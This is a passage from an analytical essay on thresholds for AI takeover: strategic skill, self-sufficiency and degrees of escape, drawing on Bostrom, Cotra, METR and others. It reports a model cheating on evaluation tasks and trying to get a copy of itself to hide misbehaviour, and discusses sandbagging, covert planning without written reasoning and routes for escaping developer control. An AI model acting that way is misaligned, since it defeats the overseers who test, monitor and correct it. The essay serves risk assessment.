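A strategist needs at least five skills, and an AI could be excellent at some of them and poor at others.

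| Skill | What it is for | Nearest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling opponents | predicting what rivals know, want and will do next | competitive games, forecasting contests |
| Long planning | keeping hundreds of steps directed at one goal | long software tasks, simulated businesses |
| Persuasion | getting people to supply work, money or access | debate experiments |
| Secrecy | keeping rivals from learning of the plan in time | tests of whether a model can recognize a test, and of how far it can reason without writing anything down |
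| Adapting | replacing a plan that has failed | simulated businesses, competitive games |

Failure in one skill can make the other four useless. A conspirator with an excellent plan and a talent for persuasion still fails if someone tells the police about the plot early on.

### Bostrom's takeover scenario

*Superintelligence 8* lists four phases in Bostrom's takeover scenario: pre-criticality, recursive self-improvement, covert preparation and overt implementation. In the first two, a seed AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI and then improves itself.

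Covert preparation requires the most strategy. The AI makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and acts docile. If its developers keep it on an isolated computer, it talks them into giving it an internet connection or hacks its way out. It then collects money and computing power, and pays or tricks people into doing physical work. Overt implementation begins once the AI is too strong to need secrecy. The AI might first attack humans and any of their machines that could resist.

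Bostrom illustrates this with a scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI designs proteins, orders the DNA by post and finds one gullible person to mix the contents of the vials. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better and better ones until it has nanotechnology. Bostrom points out that only designing the proteins and building the improved machines are beyond human ability. People talk strangers into following instructions every day, and a human thought up the whole plan. The AI therefore combines superhuman technology research with ordinary strategy, which makes the strategy threshold look low. But its strategic task is easy because nobody is looking for it. It would need to be a much better strategist if the DNA company checked its orders and the developer read the AI's messages.

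Bostrom also stipulates that the AI would not adopt a plan so stupid that people today can foresee its failure. That is a fair description of a superhuman strategist, but it also protects the scenario from every specific objection, since the AI would have thought of it too. A critic has to argue that no AI will become that skilled, or that such skill can't give it so much power.

### The wise-singleton threshold

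In the same chapter, Bostrom defines a threshold for an agent that nobody opposes. He uses "singleton" for a political order that is coordinated enough to act as one and has no outside opponents. A "wise" singleton is patient and careful about risks to its own survival. It meets the wise-singleton sustainability threshold if its abilities would let it eventually colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe.

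Bostrom thinks this threshold is low and that humanity passed it long ago. A united and patient humanity could postpone dangerous technologies until it had improved its education and its collective decisions. Natural disasters big enough to end the species are rare, so it would have time to wait. Bostrom suggests that people 20,000 years ago, who had stone axes and fire, may already have been above the threshold.

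The argument works only because there are no opponents, since patience is a good strategy only for an agent that nobody can overtake. An unopposed agent whose capabilities grow by 0.1% a year will multiply them about 22,000 times in 10,000 years, so a slow start only delays it. But if a rival's capabilities grow by 2% a year, they will multiply about a thousandfold in 350 years, while the first agent's will grow by 42%.

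Passing the wise-singleton threshold is therefore poor evidence that an AI is dangerous. Humanity passes it and still doesn't control its own future, because, as Bostrom says, humanity is neither wise nor a singleton. The threshold describes what an agent could do after getting rid of its competitors, but it would need strategic ability to get rid of them.

Bostrom suggests that a modest lead might be enough. Suppose an AI project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish while its nearest rival was still three months away from having an AI that drives its own improvement. This result depends on the final stage being short. If that stage took a year, the rival would be halfway through it when the leader finished, and might be strong enough to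 resist.

### Why strategy is the hardest threshold to measure

A biologist can test a model on a harmless organism, but there is no harmless version of seizing a country. Testers can reproduce the planning, but people who know they are in an exercise will defend themselves less strongly, or at least differently, than they would against a real takeover.

Luck also makes strategic skill hard to measure. Suppose a strategist wins 60% of contests in which an average player would win half. An observer would need about 200 contests to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the strategist won 54%, the observer would need about 1,200. No general has fought that many comparable campaigns, and a takeover attempt might happen only once.

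The third problem is concealment. An AI that expects people to restrict it if it looks capable has a reason to do badly on purpose. An AI can hide any dangerous ability, but hiding takes strategic skill, so the better a model is at strategy, the weaker its low scores are as evidence that it lacks the ability. Testers have had to rely on proxy tests that each measure part of strategic ability, mostly the parts an AI has little reason to hide.

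### Long tasks and simulated businesses

The best-known measure of long planning comes from the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert takes, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

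$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour ones.

Using an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate of doubling, a 12-hour horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two and a half years.

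The measurements have become much less reliable, though. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Metavert, the newest frontier models had no horizon figure as of October 2026.

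Marking cheats as failures is sensible in a measure of software skill, but less obviously so in a measure of strategy, because much of what strategists do is find ways to win that the other side hadn't thought to forbid. The tasks also have clear goals and no opponent. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and most strategic problems are very messy.

Simulated businesses add some of that mess. In January 2026, Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.5 still could not run a profitable vending machine. Three months later, *YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) had twelve models each run a startup for a simulated year. The models managed employees, chose contracts and met a growing payroll, while some clients worked against them. Only three consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million, and GLM-5 came close at a fraction of the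 running cost.

Each model had only three runs. A model with a 50% chance of making a profit in each run would profit in all three one time in eight, so one or two of twelve such models could look consistent by chance alone. The best model's sixfold gain is harder to explain by luck. Some of the models that failed took on too much work in parallel, and early mistakes compound in this simulation.

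### Games, persuasion and secrecy

*Beyond Scaling* (2026) introduces STAR, a benchmark in which language models play one another in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It scores wins, how efficiently a model carries out its strategy, and how stable the strategy remains. The results showed a gap between how well models reason in the abstract and how well they act under time pressure.

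Zero-sum games leave out bargaining, since the players have nothing to offer each other. The board game Diplomacy includes it, because its seven players need alliances and are free to break them. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which negotiated in ordinary language, played 40 online games and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero is now old, and it learned a game with fixed rules and a small board. War games about real crises are closer to the threshold, but nobody knows what the right move in a nuclear crisis would have been, so judges can score only whether a model's choices look reasonable.

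Persuasion trials usually measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. In a trial that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Among debates where GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. The people it was compared with were ordinary participants, and a professional negotiator or fraudster might have done better. Changing someone's opinion on a policy is also very different from getting them to hand over a password.

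Secrecy depends on situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether people are testing or watching it. Testers can measure this by mixing records of tests with records of ordinary use and asking the model to tell them apart. METR noticed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment as it worked. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

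METR took some comfort from this, because a model that misbehaves so openly is probably not hiding something worse. It would be more worried by a later model with a much cleaner record, which might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means testers can't tell from a clean record alone whether a model is behaving well or concealing its misbehaviour.

Developers can still read the reasoning that models write before answering, but a model that could plan without writing would escape that check. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier forecast based on the same test suite was that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Half an hour of an expert's work is enough to think of a lie and check it for inconsistencies, but far too little for the covert preparation Bostrom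 describes, so a model with a long secret plan would still have to write parts of it down.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is the part of strategy with the best data, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a hit rate means little by itself, since anyone can get a high one by predicting that the sun will rise. Contests therefore compare forecasters on the same questions. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in such contests.

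In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. Half of the questions in the institute's benchmark are about data series such as share prices, where a machine has an advantage because it can look up many figures. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and on these Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecast.

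The institute extrapolates from predictions the superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment, the company that organizes superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. The objection is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in making it. The company also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market by relying heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the AI's estimate fluctuated below 90%. Rates were cut, but a single decision is weak evidence that superforecasters are better than the AI.

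Copying market prices may explain part of the AI systems' success. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether anyone reliably beat it. As of August 11, none of the 527 forecasters had, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An AI can therefore match superforecasters on these questions by repeating the market price, but a strategist can't do this in a situation that has no market price.

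On the forecasting site Metaculus, humans were still ahead of the best single model in May 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which brings together eleven of the site's analyses, reports that a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with the widest margin in the last. A straight-line projection has simple bots catching up around June 2027. The results of the two benchmarks are compatible if AI roughly matches a good individual working alone but does not yet match a good team. Developers have released much stronger models since May, so the human lead may now be smaller.

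### Is there room above trained humans?

If the best humans are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve, AI may catch up with them and then stop. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for something close to this. Machines can far outperform people at chess because human limitations matter so much there, but an election may be decided by a scandal that nobody could have foreseen. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They also think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, since using tools is part of human intelligence. If they are right, superhuman strategy of the kind a takeover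 needs may not be possible.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that events have falsified these predictions or soon will, and cites the history of chess as a parallel. This claim is premature for forecasting, because the prediction was about teams, and the best evidence still shows the teams ahead. It is also premature for persuasion, because losing a debate about policy has no consequences for the loser.

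How far AI can surpass humans matters more than whether it surpasses them at all. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, tries to estimate this margin for forecasting. It starts from a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3 to 6%. That suggests a low ceiling. But sports leagues deliberately try to produce close contests, and professional forecasters on Metaculus have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports results imply is possible.

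Alexander then uses a scale on which professional superforecasters score 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and perfect foresight 100. Three rough analogies with past improvements, including chess, put the best possible AI at 56, 65 or 85. If a market were stuck at 50% on an event that will happen, these AIs would put the probability at 54%, 56% or 62%. These are guesses, as Alexander admits, but they show how both camps could be partly right, since AI could beat every human forecaster and still get almost half of the hardest questions wrong.

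However, an AI might not need deeper insight if it can act faster, in more places and with better coordination. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, makes a version of this argument based on the number of copies that could run at once. An AI that wins 54% of even bets has only a slight advantage in one bet, but after 1,000 independent bets it has a better than 99% chance of being ahead. Small advantages add up where an AI can try many times and no single loss is fatal, as in trading or looking for flaws in software, but much less in a coup, where one failure may rule out another attempt.

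Recruiting an accomplice falls between these cases. Suppose each stranger an AI approaches has a chance $s$ of agreeing to help and a chance $r$ of reporting it to someone who shuts it down, and otherwise ignores it. The chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is

$$\frac{s}{s + r}$$

If one person in 1,000 agrees and nobody ever reports the attempt, an AI that sends 10,000 messages will almost certainly persuade someone, even if it isn't especially persuasive. If one person in 100 reports it, the chance falls to 9%, however many messages the AI sends. The AI could then improve its odds only by persuading better, choosing its targets better or making reports less effective. Sending more messages can therefore make up for weak persuasion only when people don't act to stop the attempts, so a limit on persuasive ability would give more protection to a society that watches for them.

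The evidence on coordination is mixed. Bostrom notes that human conspirators have to worry about infiltrators and about being overthrown by one another, whereas a single unified AI would not. Copies of one model might come close to that unity, and GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to enlist another copy are an early sign of it. But OpenAI caught those attempts, and some startups in He and colleagues' simulation failed by doing too much in parallel, which suggests that adding workers doesn't automatically produce a better plan.

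Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI tools. This is their best reply to the argument from speed and numbers, because defenders with such tools could be fast and numerous too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. The comparison assumes the tools are loyal to their users. If the defenders' assistants were copies of the AI they were defending against, their help might be worse than none.

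A test of the strategy threshold could pit the AI against trained people who have independent AI tools and know that something is working against them. The test could last several months, with the AI running as many copies as its developer can afford. Even an AI that won such contests repeatedly would still need people to keep its power stations running.

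## The self-sufficiency threshold

Cotra's January 2026 definition of self-sufficient AI covers the AIs together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots. It requires that they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. "Indefinitely" means until the AIs approach hard physical limits, such as the largest AI population the Earth could support.

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed a similar test for AGI about a year earlier. According to Coinlive, he defined AGI as an AI powerful enough to continue civilization by itself if all humans disappeared and it had a robot body. He admitted that this would be very difficult to measure, but thought it captured the change from a tool that relies on constant human input to a self-sufficient form of life.

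Buterin's test assumes the AI is given robots, whereas Cotra's requires that the robots already exist. An AI with the necessary skills but no robots would therefore pass Buterin's test and fail Cotra's. A population of machines that only copied themselves would pass Cotra's test, though few people would call it a civilization.

Neither test measures general intelligence. Bacteria sustain themselves without being intelligent. A machine that met Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence would still fail Cotra's test if it ran in one data centre and people did all the maintenance.

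### What the machines would have to do

If everyone died tonight, the AIs' first problem would be electricity, because chips stop working as soon as they lose power. Machines would have to run the power stations and keep them supplied with fuel and spare parts.

The AIs would soon have to make repairs, which Cotra compares to the way our bodies constantly fight decay. With hardware like today's, the AIs would operate swarms of robots to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house the chips. Some of these robots would have to build and repair the others, because robots wear out too.

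The AIs could run their first extra copies on existing hardware by making their code more efficient or training smaller models to imitate them. Those savings would eventually run out. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into them with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also have to build data centres and power stations for the new chips.

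The AIs would need new chips even to keep their numbers steady. If $N_t$ is the number of working chips in year $t$, $d$ is the share that fail each year and $b_t$ is the number of new ones, then

$$N_{t+1} = (1-d)\,N_t + b_t$$

Suppose the AIs start with 10 million chips and a fifth of them fail each year. They must make 2 million a year to maintain that supply. If they make none, they will have about 1.1 million left after ten years. A well-stocked data centre might therefore survive for a long time without being self-sufficient, and the AIs could use that time to learn skills they lacked when the last human died.

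The final requirement is new science. Over a long enough period, the AIs would use up their easiest sources of energy and raw materials and have to find others. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids. Cotra thinks their hardware would end up unrecognizable, and might consist of microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. That would require knowledge well beyond what humans have now, so the word "indefinitely" makes the definition much more demanding.

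### The link to extinction

Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would die out as well.

This reasoning assumes that the AIs want to survive, at least as a means to something else, and that they judge their own readiness correctly. AIs that overestimated their robots could kill everyone and then break down over the following decade. A person who used AI to make a pathogen might not care what happened to the AI. The absence of self-sufficient AI is therefore reassuring only about competent AIs with long-term plans, and even they could seize power while still relying on people for physical work.

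Cotra expects that an AI attempting a takeover today would try to become less dependent on people, and that others could watch for signs of this. The AI might trick or force people into building the infrastructure it needed, perhaps in secret.

### Why deployment is part of the definition

Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as skill. She considers this an advantage because the forecast then covers how quickly industry will hand over the work, which people disagree about.

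Cotra expects the handover to be quick. AI companies, chip factories and chip-equipment makers would automate quickly because automated production would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AIs had the necessary skills. AI companies already automate as much of their research as they can, and they could buy or build the other parts of the supply chain if the owners were slow to automate.

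Including deployment makes the threshold harder to use in a company's safety rules. Testers can check a model's knowledge of virology before release, but self-sufficiency depends on both the model and the surrounding economy. A model could fall short one year and pass five years later, with no change to its weights, if factories built enough robots in the meantime.

However, governments can see and regulate robots and factories. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) points out that people could delay self-sufficiency to keep their physical work as a bargaining chip, but warns that this could entrench a conflict with AIs that wanted to survive. The delay would also mean giving up some of the profits that Cotra expects companies to race for.

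### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no condition, but automation happens by degrees. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) divides automation into three stages that apply to any sector of the economy. The stages depend on how much the sector would produce with both humans and AIs ($Y$), with AIs alone ($Y_{\text{AI}}$) and with humans alone ($Y_{\text{H}}$).

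| Stage | What it means | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | machines can produce something without any people | $Y_{\text{AI}} > 0$ |
| Parity | losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people | $Y_{\text{AI}} > Y_{\text{H}}$ |
| Supremacy | output would rise if the people left | $Y_{\text{AI}} > Y$ |

Suppose a sector produces 100 units with humans and AIs together, 30 without the humans and 45 without the AIs. The AIs are adequate because they can produce more than zero alone. They are short of parity because removing the humans lowers output by 70 units, while removing the AIs lowers it by 55. The AIs would reach parity once they could produce more than 45 units alone, and supremacy once they could produce more than 100.

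The two losses in this example add up to 125, more than the sector's whole output, because humans and AIs need each other for much of the work. In Cotra's own example, farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without human workers, so the machines are not even adequate. Chess is the opposite case. A human can still contribute to a draw by letting the computer choose every move, but doesn't help a player who wants as many wins as possible for the money.

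Parity has a weakness as a measure of AI progress: a sector could reach it because people forgot how to work without AI. If the humans in the example lost so much skill that they could produce only 25 units alone, the sector would reach parity even though the AIs had not improved.

Cotra applies the stages to both AI research and AI production, giving six milestones. Production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories, their equipment and power plants. Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency but slightly easier to reach. If AIs alone could make 30 units of hardware a year while 40 wore out, they would have reached adequacy but would still die out. Supremacy in production is far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that humans would then be worse than useless at almost any task with a physical goal, and that every country would rely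 on a fully automated military.

### When the six milestones might arrive

In April 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she expected research adequacy within a couple of years and would not be totally shocked if it had already happened. Probably nobody would notice, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. She thought parity might take another couple of years, and that millions of AIs doing research would then bring supremacy within one more year. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) gives early 2030 as Cotra's date for research parity and early 2031 as Redwood Research researcher Ryan Greenblatt's.

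The production milestones depend mainly on how fast companies can install AI and manufacture robots for it to operate. Elicit suggests that the whole production pipeline could be automated in "perhaps 2032". A summary of Greenblatt's forecasts, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, gives late 2034 for parity in the AI supply chain and in conflict combined. Cotra forecast in January that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten.

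| Stage | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | by about 2028 (Cotra) | perhaps 2032 (Elicit); more likely than not by early 2036 (implied by Cotra's forecast of self-sufficiency) |
| Parity | early 2030 (Cotra); early 2031 (Greenblatt) | late 2034, including conflict (Greenblatt) |
| Supremacy | within a year of parity (Cotra) | some time after parity |

The research dates already look late. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found Anthropic's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before. AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing, though METR redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative.

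Cotra estimates that the speed-up would require AI to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Her simple model treats research labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so ten times the labour produces $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the research. Taking the AIs away would therefore cut research output to about 32% of its present level, and Anthropic's AIs would reach parity if they could produce more than that without the researchers. The tenfold gain doesn't establish whether they could, because a tool can make people much more productive and still be unable to work without them.

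Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same investigation. They forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a milestone very close to research parity. It is roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best ones without AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the investigation, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

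If they are right, research parity will come about three years earlier than Cotra expected in April. Production parity need not come that much earlier, because faster research doesn't directly make more robots. Cotra argues that the delay between the two could be short because the resulting AIs could learn physical skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's AIs need.

### Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee

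Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects self-sufficiency to take far longer. In a 2026 debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave a median estimate of 50 years. He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20%.

They disagree less about AI's intelligence than these numbers suggest. Lee had said beforehand that he wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. His doubts are about bodies, practical know-how and the enormous number of things an industrial economy needs.

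Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their "brains" are poor, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply the right force to a fragile object. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

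Cotra asked whether it would be reasonable to extrapolate if robot production were doubling every year and everyone agreed the robots were good enough. If production started at 10,000 robots a year, the total would reach about 10 million after ten years and pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Changing the number of robots needed by a factor of ten would therefore move the date by only three or four years.

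However, Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* gives two reasons to distrust the present trend. Doubling is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing. Epoch AI still counts the trend as some evidence, because most of the investment that would make large-scale production cheaper has not happened yet.

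Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably once production takes off, but says this leaves out repairs. A factory that makes a million robots a year can sustain 10 million working robots if each lasts ten years. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair it, the same factory could sustain only about 19,000. Durability could therefore matter more than the number of factories, and it is harder to forecast. Lee compares the problem to self-driving cars, whose software handled 99% of cases about ten years ago and then took unpredictably long to deal with the rest.

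Even with good robots, the AIs would need to know what to do with them. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

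Cotra gives two answers. The first is that AI companies, already limited by a shortage of chips, would have a financial reason to train AIs on this knowledge while the workers were still there. The second is that the AIs might be intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first answer is stronger, because AIs that learned only after everyone had died would have limited time. In the earlier example, they would lose nine-tenths of their chips in ten years.

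Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that trial and error would be enough. It describes AIs that did many months of useful software work when they could easily check their results and keep correcting their mistakes. They did much worse where results were hard to check or the work needed good judgement. Results are hard to check in a chip factory. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), geohot notes that a chip takes three months to make, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips could try only four times a year. Simulations and measurements partway through would help, but someone would first have to know which measurements mattered.

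The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, asked how anyone could automate the making of the thousands of less profitable products that chips and power plants depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do much of this work. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of material, and she thinks robots will learn physical skills in the same way.

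Lee expects something closer to 99% automation. A specialized robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can bring it parts and repair it. Companies would have little reason to replace that person, so people and robots could keep working together for a long time.

A calculation shows why the last 1% matters. If the AIs depend on 1,000 products and have an independent 99% chance of being able to make each one, their chance of being able to make them all is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. But this assumes each product is a separate problem. If Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, one advance could solve most of the problems together, and the chance would be far higher.

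The hardware maker geohot, whose company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, supports Lee's point about supply chains. Suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, and a boat from China takes three weeks no matter how intelligent the customer is. These problems are a good reason to expect delays, but they don't rule out self-sufficiency, and even geohot thinks that machines or human-machine hybrids will probably succeed humanity eventually.

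Lee's most damaging claim for Cotra's forecast is that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. If he is right, even if such a prototype existed in 2027, AI would probably not be self-sufficient by early 2036. For Cotra's forecast to hold, the AIs would need to manage with fewer robots, greatly speed up manufacturing, or do without robots.

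She takes the last possibility seriously. Very intelligent AIs might direct laboratory work that led to small, partly biological machines that copied themselves, which would require something like the mastery of biology that Yudkowsky describes. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that we have built aeroplanes but have no idea how to build a bird that can land on a branch. Here they disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology, and they can't resolve that with data about robots.

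Progress in robotics could still show whether Cotra or Lee is closer to being right about the ordinary route. Cotra would watch how fast robotic hands improve, how many humanoids factories make and how much of the AI supply chain machines take over. Lee would focus on humanoids, including their cost and ease of repair, because specialized robots could spread quickly while people still do essential jobs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports an intermediate view from the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027 but has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

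### Counting the people still needed

Nobody can test self-sufficiency directly, because the test would require every human to disappear. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and people still do a few jobs throughout the supply chain. It would be unclear whether those people were necessary or merely convenient. Closing one factory to people for a month would provide some evidence, but the factory would still receive parts and electricity from places where people worked.

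In the debate, Cotra therefore proposed a weaker measure, the number of people needed to sustain a given population of AIs. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions. That number would have to halve about every eight months to fall from 30 million to 1,000 in ten years. Researchers could begin to track it by listing every step in making and powering chips and recording which steps people do.

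Cotra asked Lee to imagine AIs sustained by a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra then suggested millions of robots with only thousands of humans. Lee rejected that too, because the remaining jobs are widely scattered and someone has to be on site for each, such as at a mine in Chile if the AIs need one.

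Suppose there are 10,000 such sites and each needs one person on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so each site needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and the AIs would need about 42,000 people even if machines did almost everything. Reducing the number of AIs wouldn't reduce this figure much, since fewer AIs would still need most of the same materials. To need only a thousand people, the AIs would have to use fewer sites or make their robots much better at handling rare problems.

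The people's skills matter as well as their number. An AI can replace any of 100,000 workers who refuse to work if they only follow instructions, but 500 specialists who alone know how to keep the chip factories running could stop everything by walking out. A falling count could therefore mislead readers about how much power people have left, unless it is reported with the time it would take to replace them.

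Yamakawa tried an earlier version of this approach in 2024, using ChatGPT to help list 21 technologies as necessary for AIs to sustain themselves. Five language models then rated how hard each would be to achieve with people present, with remote help and with no help. Yamakawa concluded that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century, but that human assistance could shorten this considerably. The ratings are weak evidence about how long it would take, since they come from the general knowledge of 2024 models. The list is also broader than survival requires, as it includes the ability to follow human ethical norms, which AIs would have little use for without humans.

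Cotra thinks one or more of the weaker milestones will matter more to policymakers than full self-sufficiency. It would be very hard for AIs to control or replace a million people they depended on, but if they needed only a few hundred, they could rely on willing helpers or people acting under threat. Most of those few hundred would work outside the company that built the AIs, so the AIs would first need a way to reach them.

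## The escape threshold

An AI that runs only on its developer's computers can reach outsiders only through channels the developer allows. Escape means leaving those computers or getting around those limits. Escapes vary widely in difficulty, from opening a forbidden web page to running hidden copies for years on computing power the AI pays for itself. A definition that requires an AI to "escape" therefore has to specify how far the AI must get.

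### Four degrees of escape

| Degree | What the AI has done | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | acted outside its test environment while still running on its developer's computers | the developer ends the run |
| Copying out | put a copy of its weights on a machine outside the company | someone deletes the copy before it runs |
| Hidden running | run on outside machines without anyone noticing | somebody notices |
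| Self-support | earned and defended enough computing power to replace the copies it loses | people shut down copies faster than it makes them |

The developer loses the most control over an escape when the system copies itself to an outside machine. Until then, the developer can end the escape by switching off its own machines. Afterwards, it needs the cooperation of whoever owns the machine with the copy, and it may not know who that is.

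Bostrom's takeover scenario covers most of the table, since the AI talks or hacks its way off an isolated computer and later collects money and computing power. Headlines about escaped AIs usually describe a breakout. "Escaping from the laboratory that built it", taken literally, requires at least copying out, because an AI that the laboratory can still switch off has not left. Even self-support falls well short of Cotra's self-sufficiency, since people would still build, power and repair the machines the AI runs on.

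An AI can also skip a degree. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights on release day, so copying them out takes no skill. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes another shortcut. Copying weights out is hard for current models, partly because the files are so large, but an agent could instead copy the much smaller set of instructions and notes that give it its character. The copy would send its requests to a commercial model over the internet. It might run unnoticed for some time without the model leaving its company, although the company could stop it by closing the account.

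### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Evaluators now at METR proposed the best-known escape threshold, called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in 2023. The AI starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a little money and a copy of its own weights. It meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends, buy more computing power and set up copies of itself with about the same starting resources. It must also cope with changes in the world and be plausibly hard to shut down. ARA therefore concerns whether an AI can support itself, assuming it has already broken out and copied its weights to the outside.

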